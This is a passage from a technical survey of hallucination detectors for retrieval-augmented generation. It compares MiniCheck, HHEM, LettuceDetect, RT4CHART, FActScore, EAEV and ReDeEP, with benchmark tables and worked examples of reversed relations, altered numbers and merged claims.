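Suppose the claim is that Harlow opened a plant the year after it bought Brightwell. One sentence could date the purchase to 2021 and the other could date the plant's opening to 2022. Removing either sentence leaves a document that is still about Harlow, Brightwell and the plant but no longer supports the claim. The original and shortened documents share most of their words, so a model can't label them correctly by counting the words each has in common with the claim.

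A second procedure starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarizes a section in one sentence, the developers delete the section's sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 checks which facts in the summary the remaining sentences still support.

The two procedures produced about 14,000 examples, and the developers added 21,000 hard cases from an existing entailment dataset to train their best model. The manufactured errors are all claims with missing support. None deliberately swaps roles or changes a number, so the method gives no particular reason to expect *MiniCheck* to catch those errors.

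The finished MiniCheck model has 770 million parameters and scores each sentence from 0 to 1 against each document. A sentence passes if it scores above 0.5 against at least one document. The developers tested the model on ten datasets of mostly machine-written claims that people had labelled. None of the errors had been inserted deliberately. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported claims, so guessing gives 50%. MiniCheck averaged 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 70.4% for the best earlier detector of similar size. Splitting each sentence into facts before checking made no consistent difference. Both MiniCheck and GPT-4 scored only 59% on one dataset, which contains answers to expert questions from language models and search engines.

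HHEM, a detector from Vectara, is simpler to use. It takes the evidence and the answer as two texts and returns a score between 0 and 1, the likelihood that the answer is faithful. It does not mark which words are unsupported or distinguish contradicted claims from baseless ones. Neither HHEM nor MiniCheck takes the query as input, so both would receive a reply such as "March 2021" without the question it answers.

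Emery, Goitia and colleagues (2025), in *HalluMix*, compared seven detectors, including HHEM, a later MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters, and Lynx, a language model with 8 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to detect hallucinations. These are some of the accuracies:

| Test material | How the errors were made | HHEM | MiniCheck-7B | Lynx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, questions about a passage | Replace the answer with a value of the same type from the same passage | 47.8% | 76.6% | 87.8% |
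| Summaries of government reports | Pair the summary with an unrelated report | 91.5% | 50.9% | 94.3% |
| Whole benchmark | Various | 74.9% | 80.8% | 80.8% |

HHEM did no better than guessing on the errors in DROP, which are correct values attached to the wrong thing, like "Brightwell had 40 employees" in the earlier example. It did very well on the summaries, but the errors there were summaries of the wrong report, which are easy to recognize by topic. MiniCheck instead flagged nearly every summary, because it checks sentences one at a time and a single failed sentence was enough to fail the whole summary.

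The DROP result doesn't prove that HHEM misses wrong numbers. Emery and colleagues added ten irrelevant chunks of text to the evidence for each faithful answer, and only to those, so false alarms may account for some of its mistakes. They also suspect that some detectors had seen parts of these datasets in training. (They work for Quotient AI, whose own detector came first overall with 82.1%.)

### Token classification

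LettuceDetect, which Kovács and Recski (2025) introduced in a paper of the same name, marks the unsupported words themselves. It works in four steps:

1. Join the evidence, the query and the answer into one text, with markers between them.
2. Pass the text through ModernBERT, a model that produces a vector for each token based on all the text before and after it.
3. Convert the vector hᵢ of each answer token into a probability that the token is unsupported.
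4. Join neighbouring tokens with a probability above 0.5 into spans.

The third step amounts to

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · hᵢ + b)))

where w and b are numbers learned in training. Kovács and Recski trained the model on the marked spans in RAGTruth. During training, only the answer tokens counted towards the model's error, since nobody wants a verdict on the words of the evidence or the query.

Unlike with embedding similarity, the vector for "Brightwell" in the answer can depend on what the evidence contains about Brightwell. The model therefore has the information needed to detect that the buyer has changed. Whether it learns to do so depends on the training examples, and reversed relations are probably rare in RAGTruth. The published scores don't show whether it does, because they use only two labels, supported and hallucinated.

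Altered numbers are easier to demonstrate. In an example from KR Labs, which publishes LettuceDetect, the evidence gives the population of France as 67 million and the answer gives it as 69 million. The software flags the error with a confidence of 0.99, but it marks the whole sentence rather than the number.

The larger of the two original models, with 396 million parameters, had these scores on the RAGTruth test set:

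| Task | Precision, answers | Recall, answers | F1, answers | F1, spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 66% | 75% | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Business descriptions | 90% | 87% | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| News summaries | 64% | 56% | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| All | 80% | 78% | 0.79 | 0.59 |

The overall answer-level F1 was well above that of GPT-4 Turbo with a simple prompt (0.63) and below that of RAG-HAT (0.84), a fine-tuned language model about 20 times as large. Every detector scores well on the business descriptions because roughly two-thirds of them contain an error. Flagging all of them would give an F1 of about 0.8. The row for questions is the best guide to performance in a retrieval system, and there one flag in three was false according to the original labels.

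Under those labels, a bit over a third of the answers contain errors, so an overall precision of 80% and recall of 78% imply a false-positive rate of about 10%. Sinha's detector had a false-positive rate of 88% on a sample of the same dataset. Sinha's threshold was set to catch more errors, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but a gap that large suggests that training on real examples helps a lot.

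It also means the model learns to accept errors like the ones RAGTruth's original annotators missed. This may partly explain why its answer-level F1 was only 0.371 on the 408 relabelled answers mentioned earlier.

### Code and tool output

A coding assistant also works from retrieved evidence, such as source files and test results. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to test whether detectors trained on ordinary text also work in this setting. For the code portion, they took real bug fixes from public software projects as correct answers and had a language model insert small errors into about half of them. One error calls `torch.cuda.set_active_device`, a plausible-sounding function that doesn't exist. Because the software made each edit, they know the exact position of every error.

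These are the span-level scores on 2,015 code answers:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-large, trained on RAGTruth | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| gpt-oss-120b with a prompt | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra (550 billion parameters) with a prompt | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| LettuceDetect-mmBERT-base (307 million), retrained | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B (2 billion), retrained | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

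The detectors that judge whole answers did no better than flagging every answer, which would have given an F1 of 0.67. MiniCheck-7B scored 0.67 and HHEM scored 0.63. MiniCheck-7B had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50, which means it flagged practically every answer.

The likely reason is that a correct bug fix contains new code. Detectors built for questions about documents treat anything absent from the evidence as a possible error, but here the user has asked for new code, so a detector has to determine whether the added lines follow from the request. Kovács and colleagues found that the large prompted models also often marked correct new lines as fabricated.

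Retraining clearly helped, but the jump from 0.17 to 0.60 overstates the model's general improvement. The same procedure inserted the errors in both the training and test data, so the model could learn what those edits tend to look like, although it could not have memorized the test code, which came from different projects. On the natural errors in RAGTruth, the retrained 2B model did slightly better than LettuceDetect-large when scored by answer (an F1 of 0.82 against 0.79) and slightly worse when scored by span (0.57 against 0.59).

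On tool output, such as test logs and search results, the retrained model's span F1 was 0.72, compared with 0.33 for gpt-oss-120b. The typical errors there are a wrong file name, count, version or status, which are similar to the altered-number error.

### Cost and speed

Small detectors used to be much cheaper than LLM judges. In 2024, checking the roughly 13,000 claims in the MiniCheck benchmark cost $0.24 with MiniCheck (about 2 cents per thousand claims) and $107 with GPT-4 (about $8 per thousand). Sinha's judge, GPT-4o mini, cost about 10 cents per thousand answers. MiniCheck's price is per sentence, so the two would cost about the same for five-sentence answers. This comparison is rough because the texts in the two studies differ in length, but it suggests that price alone is no longer a strong reason to avoid a small judge like GPT-4o mini.

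Speed is a better reason to use LettuceDetect. It can process 30 to 60 answers per second on a single graphics card, so a product can check every answer before the user sees it. However, Kovács and Recski limit its input to 4,096 tokens, which is enough for everything in RAGTruth but not for an agent that has read several long files. The retrained 2B model accepts 32,768 tokens and is more accurate than the retrained 307-million-parameter model (a span F1 of 0.69 against 0.64 across the whole benchmark), but the smaller model is cheaper to run.

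Sinha suggests using embedding similarity as a first filter and sending only the flagged answers to a language model. This would save few calls to the language model on RAGTruth and HaluEval. By Sinha's figures, a filter that catches about 95% of the errors would also flag 88% of the good answers in RAGTruth and 100% of those in HaluEval. LettuceDetect would be a more useful first filter, but at its standard threshold it would miss about 22% of the bad answers in RAGTruth, and a lower threshold would flag more of the good ones.

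## Language models as judges, by whole answer and by claim

A judge is a general language model prompted to detect hallucinations. It needs no training on labelled errors, and a developer can change what it looks for by rewriting the prompt. The judge can read the whole answer at once, or a program can first split the answer into claims for the judge to check separately. Splitting locates errors more precisely, but it takes more computation and can make some kinds of error harder to detect.

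### Judging the whole answer

The prompt for a whole-answer judge usually contains the query, the evidence, the answer, the possible verdicts and the output format. In a typical prompt, from Zhang (2026), *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, the judge must consider correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, and must not let style affect the verdict. The judge returns a JSON object (structured text that a program can read) with a verdict, a score, a summary of the evidence and a list of unsupported or missing points. The verdict is "supported", "partially supported" or "unsupported".

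Small differences in the prompt's wording change what the judge measures. Zhang's prompt counts an omission as a fault, which would be wrong for a detector of grounding errors, because an incomplete answer can still be faithful. The judge prompt in *VeriGraph* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, requires one label for whether the evidence is about the claim and another for whether it is enough to support the claim. This should make a judge less likely to accept a passage just because it is on the right topic.

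Some detectors use the model's probabilities instead of its written verdict. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had a model say whether the evidence supports a claim, and computed

P(support) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. A developer can then choose a threshold, as with the smaller detectors. The score is not calibrated, though, so the share of claims scoring 0.75 that are supported may not be 75%.

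*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes judges' well-known tendencies to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position (first or last), and their own answers. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) adds a preference for eloquent answers over more accurate ones. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that self-preference is hard to measure, since a model may rate its own text higher simply because the text is better.

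Most of this research had judges compare or grade answers for general quality. A grounding detector reads one answer at a time, so position bias matters less. Length and style also seem to matter less for newer judges with a clear task. When Zhang padded answers with a meaningless sentence, at most 10% of the verdicts from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 changed.

Outside knowledge is a bigger problem for this task. In *RefChecker*, Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024) found that Claude 2 often labelled baseless claims as contradicted because it relied on what it had learned in training. Its F1 on baseless claims was below 0.2. Claude 2 is very old, but Zhang's results suggest that newer judges also rely on outside knowledge. For 40 answers about common misconceptions, Zhang replaced each reference text with the one from another example. This should usually leave a true answer unsupported, yet at most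 5% of the verdicts changed. The judges did not ignore the reference entirely, since their accuracy fell to between 55% and 75% when Zhang removed it.

### Three judges, one set of repairs

Mulakkayala and colleagues show how much a result can depend on the choice of judge. They started with 916 answers from the RAGTruth test set that a trained detector had flagged. A rule-based program split these into 7,926 claims, and Qwen2.5-32B scored each claim against its source. The 3,014 claims that scored below 0.5 went to three kinds of repair:

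- Deletion: remove the claim.
- Replacement: substitute a piece of the source text, or delete the claim if the substitute fails a check.
- Rewriting: have a smaller model rewrite the claim, then fall back on replacement and deletion.

Three language models then judged the original and repaired answers with the same prompt. An answer counted as hallucinated if the judge marked at least one span in it.

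| Judge | Original answers | After deletion | After rewriting | Cut from rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 65.2% | 28.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 70.5% | 20.9 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 97.7% | 1.5 points |

With Qwen as the judge, rewriting appeared to fix almost a third of the bad answers, but with Gemma the same rewrites appeared to fix almost none. The ranking of the methods was the same with each judge, with deletion removing the most errors and rewriting the fewest, although for Llama the difference between replacement and rewriting could be due to chance. This measure unfairly favors deletion, since an empty answer contains no errors. Deletion kept only 64.3% of the text, compared with 80.1% for rewriting.

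RAGTruth's annotators had found no errors in 176 of the 916 answers. Before any repair, Qwen flagged 74% of these, Llama 78% and Gemma 98%. Some of those flags are probably right, because the annotators missed many errors and a detector had already flagged all of these answers. But a judge that flags nearly everything, as Gemma did, can't measure an improvement. Agreement between pairs of judges, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.07 to 0.48. All three models date from 2024 and nobody tuned the prompt for each one, so better judges might agree more.

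The claim scores had a similar problem. Qwen flagged 86% of the claims that overlapped a human-marked error, but 60% of the claims it flagged did not overlap one. As a result, the pipeline edited 83.5% of the answers that annotators considered clean. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 only raised precision from 40% to 46%.

One of the repaired claims was "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supports the prison term but not the date. The splitter had left both in one claim, so deleting the claim removed the prison term as well as the date.

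### Splitting an answer into claims

The best-known method of this kind is FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 to check biographies written by language models. GPT-3.5 splits the biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each. A second model then uses passages from Wikipedia to judge each fact true or false. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) defines the score as the share of atomic facts that the knowledge source supports, which is the same fraction as the faithfulness score in RAGAS. FActScore measures factual correctness when the source is Wikipedia. A detector of grounding errors instead checks each fact against the passages that the RAG system retrieved.

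Instructions for splitting text into claims differ on whether the model should rephrase them. The prompt in *MaxIM* (2026), a study of summarization, requires each claim to be a complete sentence that makes sense by itself, with nouns in place of "it" and "they". But a model that rephrases a claim may also correct it, the risk described earlier with the question about when Brightwell bought Harlow. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* avoids this risk by copying claims word for word, but the judge can then receive "It had 120 employees" with nothing to show what "it" refers to.

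Splitters seem to make few outright mistakes on ordinary text. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims from 15 answers by hand. One claim misreported the answer, and another 13 (3.2%) lacked context they needed. These figures don't show how often a splitter silently corrects an obvious error in an answer.

### RT4CHART and the free-trial answer

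RT4CHART, the detector by Yu and colleagues, combines splitting with two rounds of checking. The evidence in their free-trial example, described earlier, has four sentences:

1. Only the free-trial plan can get the promotional extension.
2. Only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity.
3. The trial lasts 14 days.
4. Eligible users may request one extension of seven days.

First, a language model splits the answer into claims, one sentence at a time. The model isn't given the evidence, so the evidence can't influence how it words the claims. It has to keep negations, quantities, dates and words like "may". Each claim is linked to the sentence it came from. The free-trial answer gives the five claims in the table.

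Next, the program cuts the evidence into overlapping chunks, and a judge checks every claim against every chunk. In the example, each chunk has two sentences, and neighbouring chunks share one.

| Claim | Sentences 1–2 | Sentences 2–3 | Sentences 3–4 | Joined label | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | Contradicted | Contradicted | Baseless | Contradicted | Contradicted |
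| Verification is not required | Contradicted | Contradicted | Baseless | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| The trial lasts 14 days | Baseless | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Verified new users can extend it once by seven days | Baseless | Baseless | Baseless | Baseless | Supported |
| The trial includes priority email support | Baseless | Baseless | Baseless | Baseless | Baseless |

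The program combines the labels in each row by a fixed rule. If any chunk contradicts the claim, the combined label is "contradicted". If no chunk contradicts it and at least one supports it, the label is "supported". Otherwise, the label is "baseless".

The judge then rechecks each claim against all the evidence. If a chunk supported or contradicted the claim, the judge receives that chunk as a hint. Otherwise, it searches without a hint. This second round corrects the label of the claim about the extension, which was wrong because the claim depends on sentences 1, 2 and 4, and no chunk contains all three.

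Finally, the program follows convention and flags the whole answer if any claim fails. It can also mark the sentence responsible and quote the evidence that conflicts with it.

### RT4CHART's results

Yu and colleagues ran the detector with GPT-4o mini as both splitter and judge, on chunks of 25 sentences that share 10 with the next chunk. These are the answer-level results on RAGTruth++, the 408 answers that Blue Guardrails relabelled:

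| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 0.921 | 0.233 | 0.371 |
| HHEM | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.424 |
| GPT-4o mini, one prompt for the whole answer | 0.861 | 0.630 | 0.727 |
| RT4CHART without the recheck | 0.851 | 0.655 | 0.740 |
| RT4CHART | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.776 |
| RT4CHART with GLM-4.7 as splitter and judge | 0.808 | 0.983 | 0.887 |

The full pipeline scores 0.776, against 0.424 for HHEM, the best competing detector. Most of that gap comes from using a language model as the judge, since GPT-4o mini reaches 0.727 with a single prompt. Splitting the answer and checking chunks adds only 0.013, about the standard deviation between repeated runs (0.014), and the recheck adds another 0.036. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7, a stronger and more expensive model, adds more than all the pipeline's steps combined.

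HHEM's perfect precision and low recall also suggest that its standard threshold of 0.5 was too cautious for these answers. A different threshold might have given a higher F1.

On RAGTruth-Enhance, RT4CHART had an F1 of 0.845 and HHEM 0.724. Yu and colleagues relabelled this dataset, using a language model to choose which answers to review, so the labels may favour errors that their detector is good at finding. About 60% of the answers contain an error according to the new labels, so a detector that flagged every answer would have an F1 of about 0.75, which is higher than HHEM's and only about 0.1 below RT4CHART's.

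RT4CHART's precision of 0.781 and recall of 0.920 on this dataset imply that it flags a bit under 40% of the good answers. For LettuceDetect, with a precision of 0.907 and a recall of 0.545, the figure is under 10%. Yu and colleagues argue that missing a hallucination can do much more harm than flagging an extra answer. That may be true in an audit, where a person reads each flagged answer, but it is less convincing for a product that blocks flagged answers.

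They also conclude that RT4CHART is robust to a change of judge. With GLM-4.7 as the judge, however, F1 rose on RAGTruth++ but fell from 0.845 to 0.795 on RAGTruth-Enhance. Recall there was 0.992 and precision 0.663, so the detector flagged roughly nine answers in ten, including about three-quarters of the good ones. This looks like a milder form of the disagreement among judges in the repair study.

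Splitting makes a much bigger difference to locating errors:

| Detector | Span F1, RAGTruth++ | Span F1, RAGTruth-Enhance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, one prompt | 0.081 | Not reported |
| LettuceDetect | 0.235 | 0.419 |
| RT4CHART | 0.404 | 0.475 |

RT4CHART's advantage over LettuceDetect comes from higher recall. The spans LettuceDetect marks are more often correct, with a span precision on RAGTruth++ of 0.912 against 0.508 for RT4CHART. The single prompt's very low score may also be partly due to how the spans were requested.

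Telling contradicted claims from baseless ones is harder. On RAGTruth-Enhance, RT4CHART had an F1 of 0.496 at identifying answers with a contradiction, compared with 0.332 for the single prompt. RT4CHART missed 59% of these answers, though it may still have flagged many of them as baseless. When it correctly identified a contradiction, its F1 for marking the conflicting passage in the evidence was 0.548, compared with 0.357 for the single prompt.

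The other settings matter less, provided the chunks are large enough. On RAGTruth-Enhance, splitting the answer all at once gave an F1 of 0.839, almost the same as the 0.844 from splitting it sentence by sentence, although only sentence-by-sentence splitting can trace a claim to its sentence. The recheck raised recall on this dataset but lowered precision, leaving F1 unchanged. Chunks of 15 sentences were clearly worse, with an F1 of 0.743 or 0.777 depending on the overlap. This was mostly due to false alarms, because a short chunk can seem to contradict a claim that the surrounding text supports.

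Checking all 2,675 answers cost $27.93, or about one cent per answer. Sinha's whole-answer judge used the same model and cost about a hundredth of that, although the texts differed in length.

RT4CHART can miss a change in certainty, such as "may" becoming "will", so it is probably poor at detecting inferences stated as fact. It also tends to flag good answers when the evidence repeats or contradicts itself.

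### Which errors survive splitting

Splitting an answer into claims should help most when the error is within a single claim, but it can hide an error in the connection between two claims. The next table shows plausible splits of some faulty answers about Harlow and Brightwell.

| Kind | Faulty answer | Claims after splitting | Is the error still visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed relation | Brightwell bought Harlow in March 2021. | Brightwell bought Harlow. The purchase was in March 2021. | Yes, in the first claim |
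| Altered number | Harlow bought Brightwell for £14 million. | Harlow bought Brightwell. Harlow paid £14 million for Brightwell. | Yes, in the second claim |
| Unsupported addition | Harlow bought Brightwell to gain its patents. | Harlow bought Brightwell. Harlow wanted Brightwell's patents. | Yes, in the second claim |
| Merged claim | Harlow bought Brightwell's Leeds plant. | Harlow bought Brightwell. There is a plant in Leeds. | No |
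| Wrong time order | Harlow opened a plant in Leeds and then bought Brightwell. | Harlow opened a plant in Leeds. Harlow bought Brightwell. | No |

Splitting the answer into claims differently can change the result. If the second claim in the merged example were "Brightwell had a plant in Leeds", a judge could detect that the passage doesn't support it.

Splitting an answer into claims can also create errors. The sentence "Dunn expects Harlow to close the Leeds plant if energy prices rise" is faithful to the evidence, but a splitter that drops the "if" clause introduces a lost condition, and one that drops "Dunn expects" introduces a wrong attribution. *CREDENCE* (2026) guards against the second error by requiring its splitter to preserve names and reporting verbs.

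### Reversed relations as triples

The RefChecker detector by Hu and colleagues turns each claim into a triple of subject, relation and object. The faulty answer becomes (Brightwell, bought, Harlow), and a judge compares it with the passage in which Harlow is the buyer. The extracting model has to state who did what, so the roles are explicit even when the original sentence is long. The method should therefore work well for reversed relations, although Hu and colleagues don't separate these from other errors in their main results.

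RefChecker compared ways of splitting answers, using 2,100 answers from seven models and about 11,000 triples labelled by annotators. Seven checkers were run on whole answers, sentences, shorter phrases like those FActScore uses, and triples. F1, averaged over the three labels, was about 10 points higher with triples than with whole answers, and about 5 points higher with sentences. The shorter phrases did worse than sentences, partly because they overlapped.

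The advantage was smaller in the setting closest to a real retrieval system, where the evidence is a set of web documents of mixed relevance. There, the share of claims RefChecker flagged in each answer had a modest correlation of 0.53 with the share people flagged, compared with 0.46 for the best earlier method.

Triples have no natural place for qualifiers such as dates. Hu and colleagues give the example (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018 and false in 2022. Similarly, (Harlow, bought, Brightwell) would pass the check even if the answer gave the wrong year, unless another triple included the date.

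### Merged claims and the two Dick Hanleys

Chiang and Lee found that FActScore can't detect when a text merges true facts about different people with the same name. A Llama 2 model wrote a biography of Dick Hanley in which he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, but the Dick Hanley born in 1936 was a swimmer, and the one who died in 1970 was an American football figure. FActScore checks each fact separately, so the biography scores 100% even though it describes a person who never existed.

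Retrieval makes this mistake easy, because a search for a name can return passages about different people who share it. Chiang and Lee collected 500 such names and gave each model the top five passages. D-FActScore, their stricter version of FActScore, groups facts that a reader would take to be about the same person and checks each group against only one person's page.

Human annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models:

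| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama ranks above Tulu on the first score and below it on the second. Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, so each fact was right, but it was worse at distinguishing between the people. An automated version of D-FActScore ranked the models in the same order as the annotators but was more lenient. For Llama, it measured a drop of 9 points, while the annotators found a drop of 16.

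The method depends on having one page per person, so it would be much harder to apply to a company's emails, where nothing labels which "J. Smith" a message is about. It also doesn't cover false connections between facts about different things. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has 14 million people *because* Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain, where both facts would pass the check.

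### True events in a false order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, directly tested errors in the order of events. They had GPT-4o mini split 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled the events, and had the model write a smooth new summary in the shuffled order. In their example, a man is violent, and his partner then leaves him and goes out with someone else. The reordered summary makes her evening out look like the cause of the violence.

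FActScore, which checks a text claim by claim, did no better than chance at telling the true summaries from the shuffled ones (AUROC 0.50). Judging the whole text at once was better but still weak (0.64). GPT-4o mini was the judge in both cases. The whole-text judge did better when the events were badly scrambled (0.69) than when only a few had moved (0.59).

The paper's own method, DoveScore, splits the text into descriptions and events and checks the order of the events as well as their truth. It beat the other splitting methods by more than 8 points and scored about the same as the whole-text judge.

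The shuffled summaries are a harsh test because they contain only one kind of error. A detector for ordinary answers could run both kinds of check and flag any answer that fails either, though this would produce more false alarms.

### Claims that keep their context

Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, argue that atomic facts are often too small. In their example, a model writes about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson and says she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. The atomic fact "Ann Jansson won a medal" can match a page about another woman with that name. They propose "molecular" facts, which contain just enough context to identify what they are about. Here, "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is enough. Adding her date of birth and her club would be too much, because few documents that mention her would include both.

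Their method first has GPT-4 Turbo identify the claim's subject and decide whether several people or things share its name. If so, the model picks a distinguishing feature, such as a profession or a place, and adds it to the claim. This depends on the model having information about the others with that name, so it seems less promising for private documents.

Added context can also cause a correct claim to be flagged. Suppose an answer calls a Blackpink record a compilation album and dates it to 2018, and the evidence supports only the date. If the splitter turns "The album was released in 2018" into "The compilation album was released in 2018", the correct claim about the date fails. Gunjal and Durrett simulated this with 812 claims and two existing prompts for adding context. About 13% of claims failed this way with the looser prompt and about 4% with the stricter one, though human checks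 confirmed only some of these cases as real losses of precision. Gunjal and Durrett estimate that about 6% of claims are at risk on average. If the risks are independent, an answer with 15 claims would have a 60% chance of at least one misplaced flag.

The verdict on the whole answer would still be right in these cases, since the answer contains an unsupported detail. But the spans would be wrong, and they are the main reason to split an answer.

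### Does splitting improve the verdict?

The evidence for splitting an answer into claims is weak when a judge only has to pass or fail the whole answer. In the *MiniCheck* experiments, splitting brought no consistent gain and multiplied the cost by two to four. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites several earlier studies that also found no consistent gain across different text lengths and checkers.

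Zhang's comparison is useful because the same judges read the same answers both ways, in a single call. On misconceptions that contradict the reference, splitting was at least as accurate for all four judges:

| Judge | Whole answer | By claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.5% | 97.5% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 93.0% | 96.3% |

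Only the last two differences are large enough to rule out chance. On another dataset the whole-answer judge did better by 7 to 16 points, but the labels there penalized incomplete answers, and a judge that checks only the claims in an answer cannot detect what is missing. That result is therefore little evidence about grounding errors. The misconceptions are also short answers with one obvious fault, so splitting them into claims can help only a little.

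*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers a reason for the mixed results. Splitting a claim raised F1 by about 0.06 when each part had its own matching evidence. When all parts shared the whole claim's evidence, splitting made almost no difference on one dataset and lowered F1 by 0.07 on another. A retrieval system is usually closer to the second case, because the model receives one set of passages for the whole answer. The chunks in RT4CHART are one way to give each claim its own evidence.

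Splitting text into claims helps most when the text is dense. *CREDENCE* reports the largest gains on scientific claims, which often combine two or three findings in one sentence. A judge that assesses such a sentence as a whole may accept it because the evidence supports only one part. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found this mistake repeatedly in compound claims that the splitter had failed to divide.

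A single prompt to a good judge seems the better default for deciding whether to show an answer. Splitting the answer into claims is worth the extra work when someone has to find and correct the error, or when answers are long and dense.

### Checking names and numbers

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, check units smaller than claims. Their method, EAEV, extracts every name, number and noun phrase from the answer and finds the piece of evidence that matches it best. It then computes three scores:

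- Identity: whether the same words appear in the evidence.
- Meaning: the embedding similarity between the two.
- Consistency: the share of numbers they have in common.

The last of these is the number of shared values divided by the number of distinct values in the two texts combined. "£40 million" compared with "Harlow bought Brightwell in March 2021 for £40 million" scores 1/2, because the evidence also contains 2021. "£14 million" scores 0. A weighted sum combines the three scores, giving more weight to consistency for numbers and more to the other two for names. A separate pattern-matching step subtracts a penalty for explicit conflicts.

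EAEV then repeats the scoring after small changes, such as removing punctuation or dropping the best-matching passage. It treats a match that disappears as fragile. This stability test helped on the datasets Jia and colleagues used, where average AUROC fell by 5.5 points without it. Dropping the best passage still seems risky, though, since a true fact may appear in only one passage.

The finished detector is a language model that they fine-tuned on these scores. It copies the answer and puts tags around unsupported names and numbers. Its answer-level AUROC, with Llama 2 13B as the base model, was:

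| Detector | RAGTruth | HotpotQA | DelucionQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 0.743 | 0.757 | 0.769 |
| RAGAS | 0.757 | 0.769 | 0.780 |
| TSV | 0.846 | 0.831 | 0.850 |
| EAEV | 0.879 | 0.881 | 0.867 |

HotpotQA questions require combining documents, and DelucionQA questions are about car manuals. EAEV beat TSV, the best competing method, by an average of 2 to 3 points across three base models. TSV uses a language model's internal signals instead of comparing texts. EAEV's AUROC was lower for single names and numbers on RAGTruth, at 0.77 to 0.78.

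Jia and colleagues did not compare EAEV with LettuceDetect or RT4CHART, and their F1 scores are hard to compare with those detectors' scores. In a test with the newer Qwen3-8B, they report a precision of 87.5%, a recall of 81.6% and an F1 of 0.754. An F1 calculated from that precision and recall would be 0.84, so the figures may be averages over the two classes.

The method's design suits detecting altered numbers and invented names, but it looks much weaker on reversed relations. If an answer has "Brightwell bought Harlow" where the evidence has Harlow buying Brightwell, both names still appear in the evidence and get a perfect identity score. Only the pattern-matching step or the fine-tuned model itself could catch the swap.

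A case that Jia and colleagues present as a success shows the difficulty. The evidence gives the height of Masherbrum as 7,821 metres and that of Khunyang Chhish as 7,823. Asked which mountain is taller, the model quoted both heights correctly but answered Masherbrum. EAEV rightly flagged the answer, but it tagged "Masherbrum" and the correct height, "7821 m", and left the faulty words, "is a taller mountain", untagged.

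## Signals from the generating model and from repeated answers

A detector that only compares texts can't determine where an answer came from. If the evidence dates Google's founding to 1998 and the model answers 1998, the date may have come from the evidence or from the model's training. Some detectors look inside the model for signs of the source, which should differ between the two cases. Others ask the model the same question again and check whether the answers agree.

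A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a vector for every token. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, including those in the evidence. A feed-forward network then adjusts each vector using patterns learned in training.

### ReDeEP

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) uses the attention heads to score how much the model relied on the evidence, and the feed-forward networks to score how much it relied on stored knowledge.

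The evidence score takes three steps for each answer token and each attention head:

1. Find the 10% of evidence tokens to which the head gives the most weight.
2. Average those tokens' vectors from the model's last layer.
3. Take the cosine between this average and the answer token's own last-layer vector.

A high cosine means that the head focused on part of the evidence and that the model wrote something similar to it.

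The stored-knowledge score uses the "logit lens", a technique that turns a vector from the middle of the model into a prediction of the next token, as if the model had stopped there. ReDeEP makes a prediction just before and just after a feed-forward network, then measures how much the two differ. A large difference suggests that the network added a lot of information from training.

ReDeEP averages both scores over the answer and combines them:

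H = α × ΣP − β × ΣE

P is the stored-knowledge score of a selected layer, E is the evidence score of a selected head, and α and β are weights. A high H suggests that the answer may contain a hallucination.

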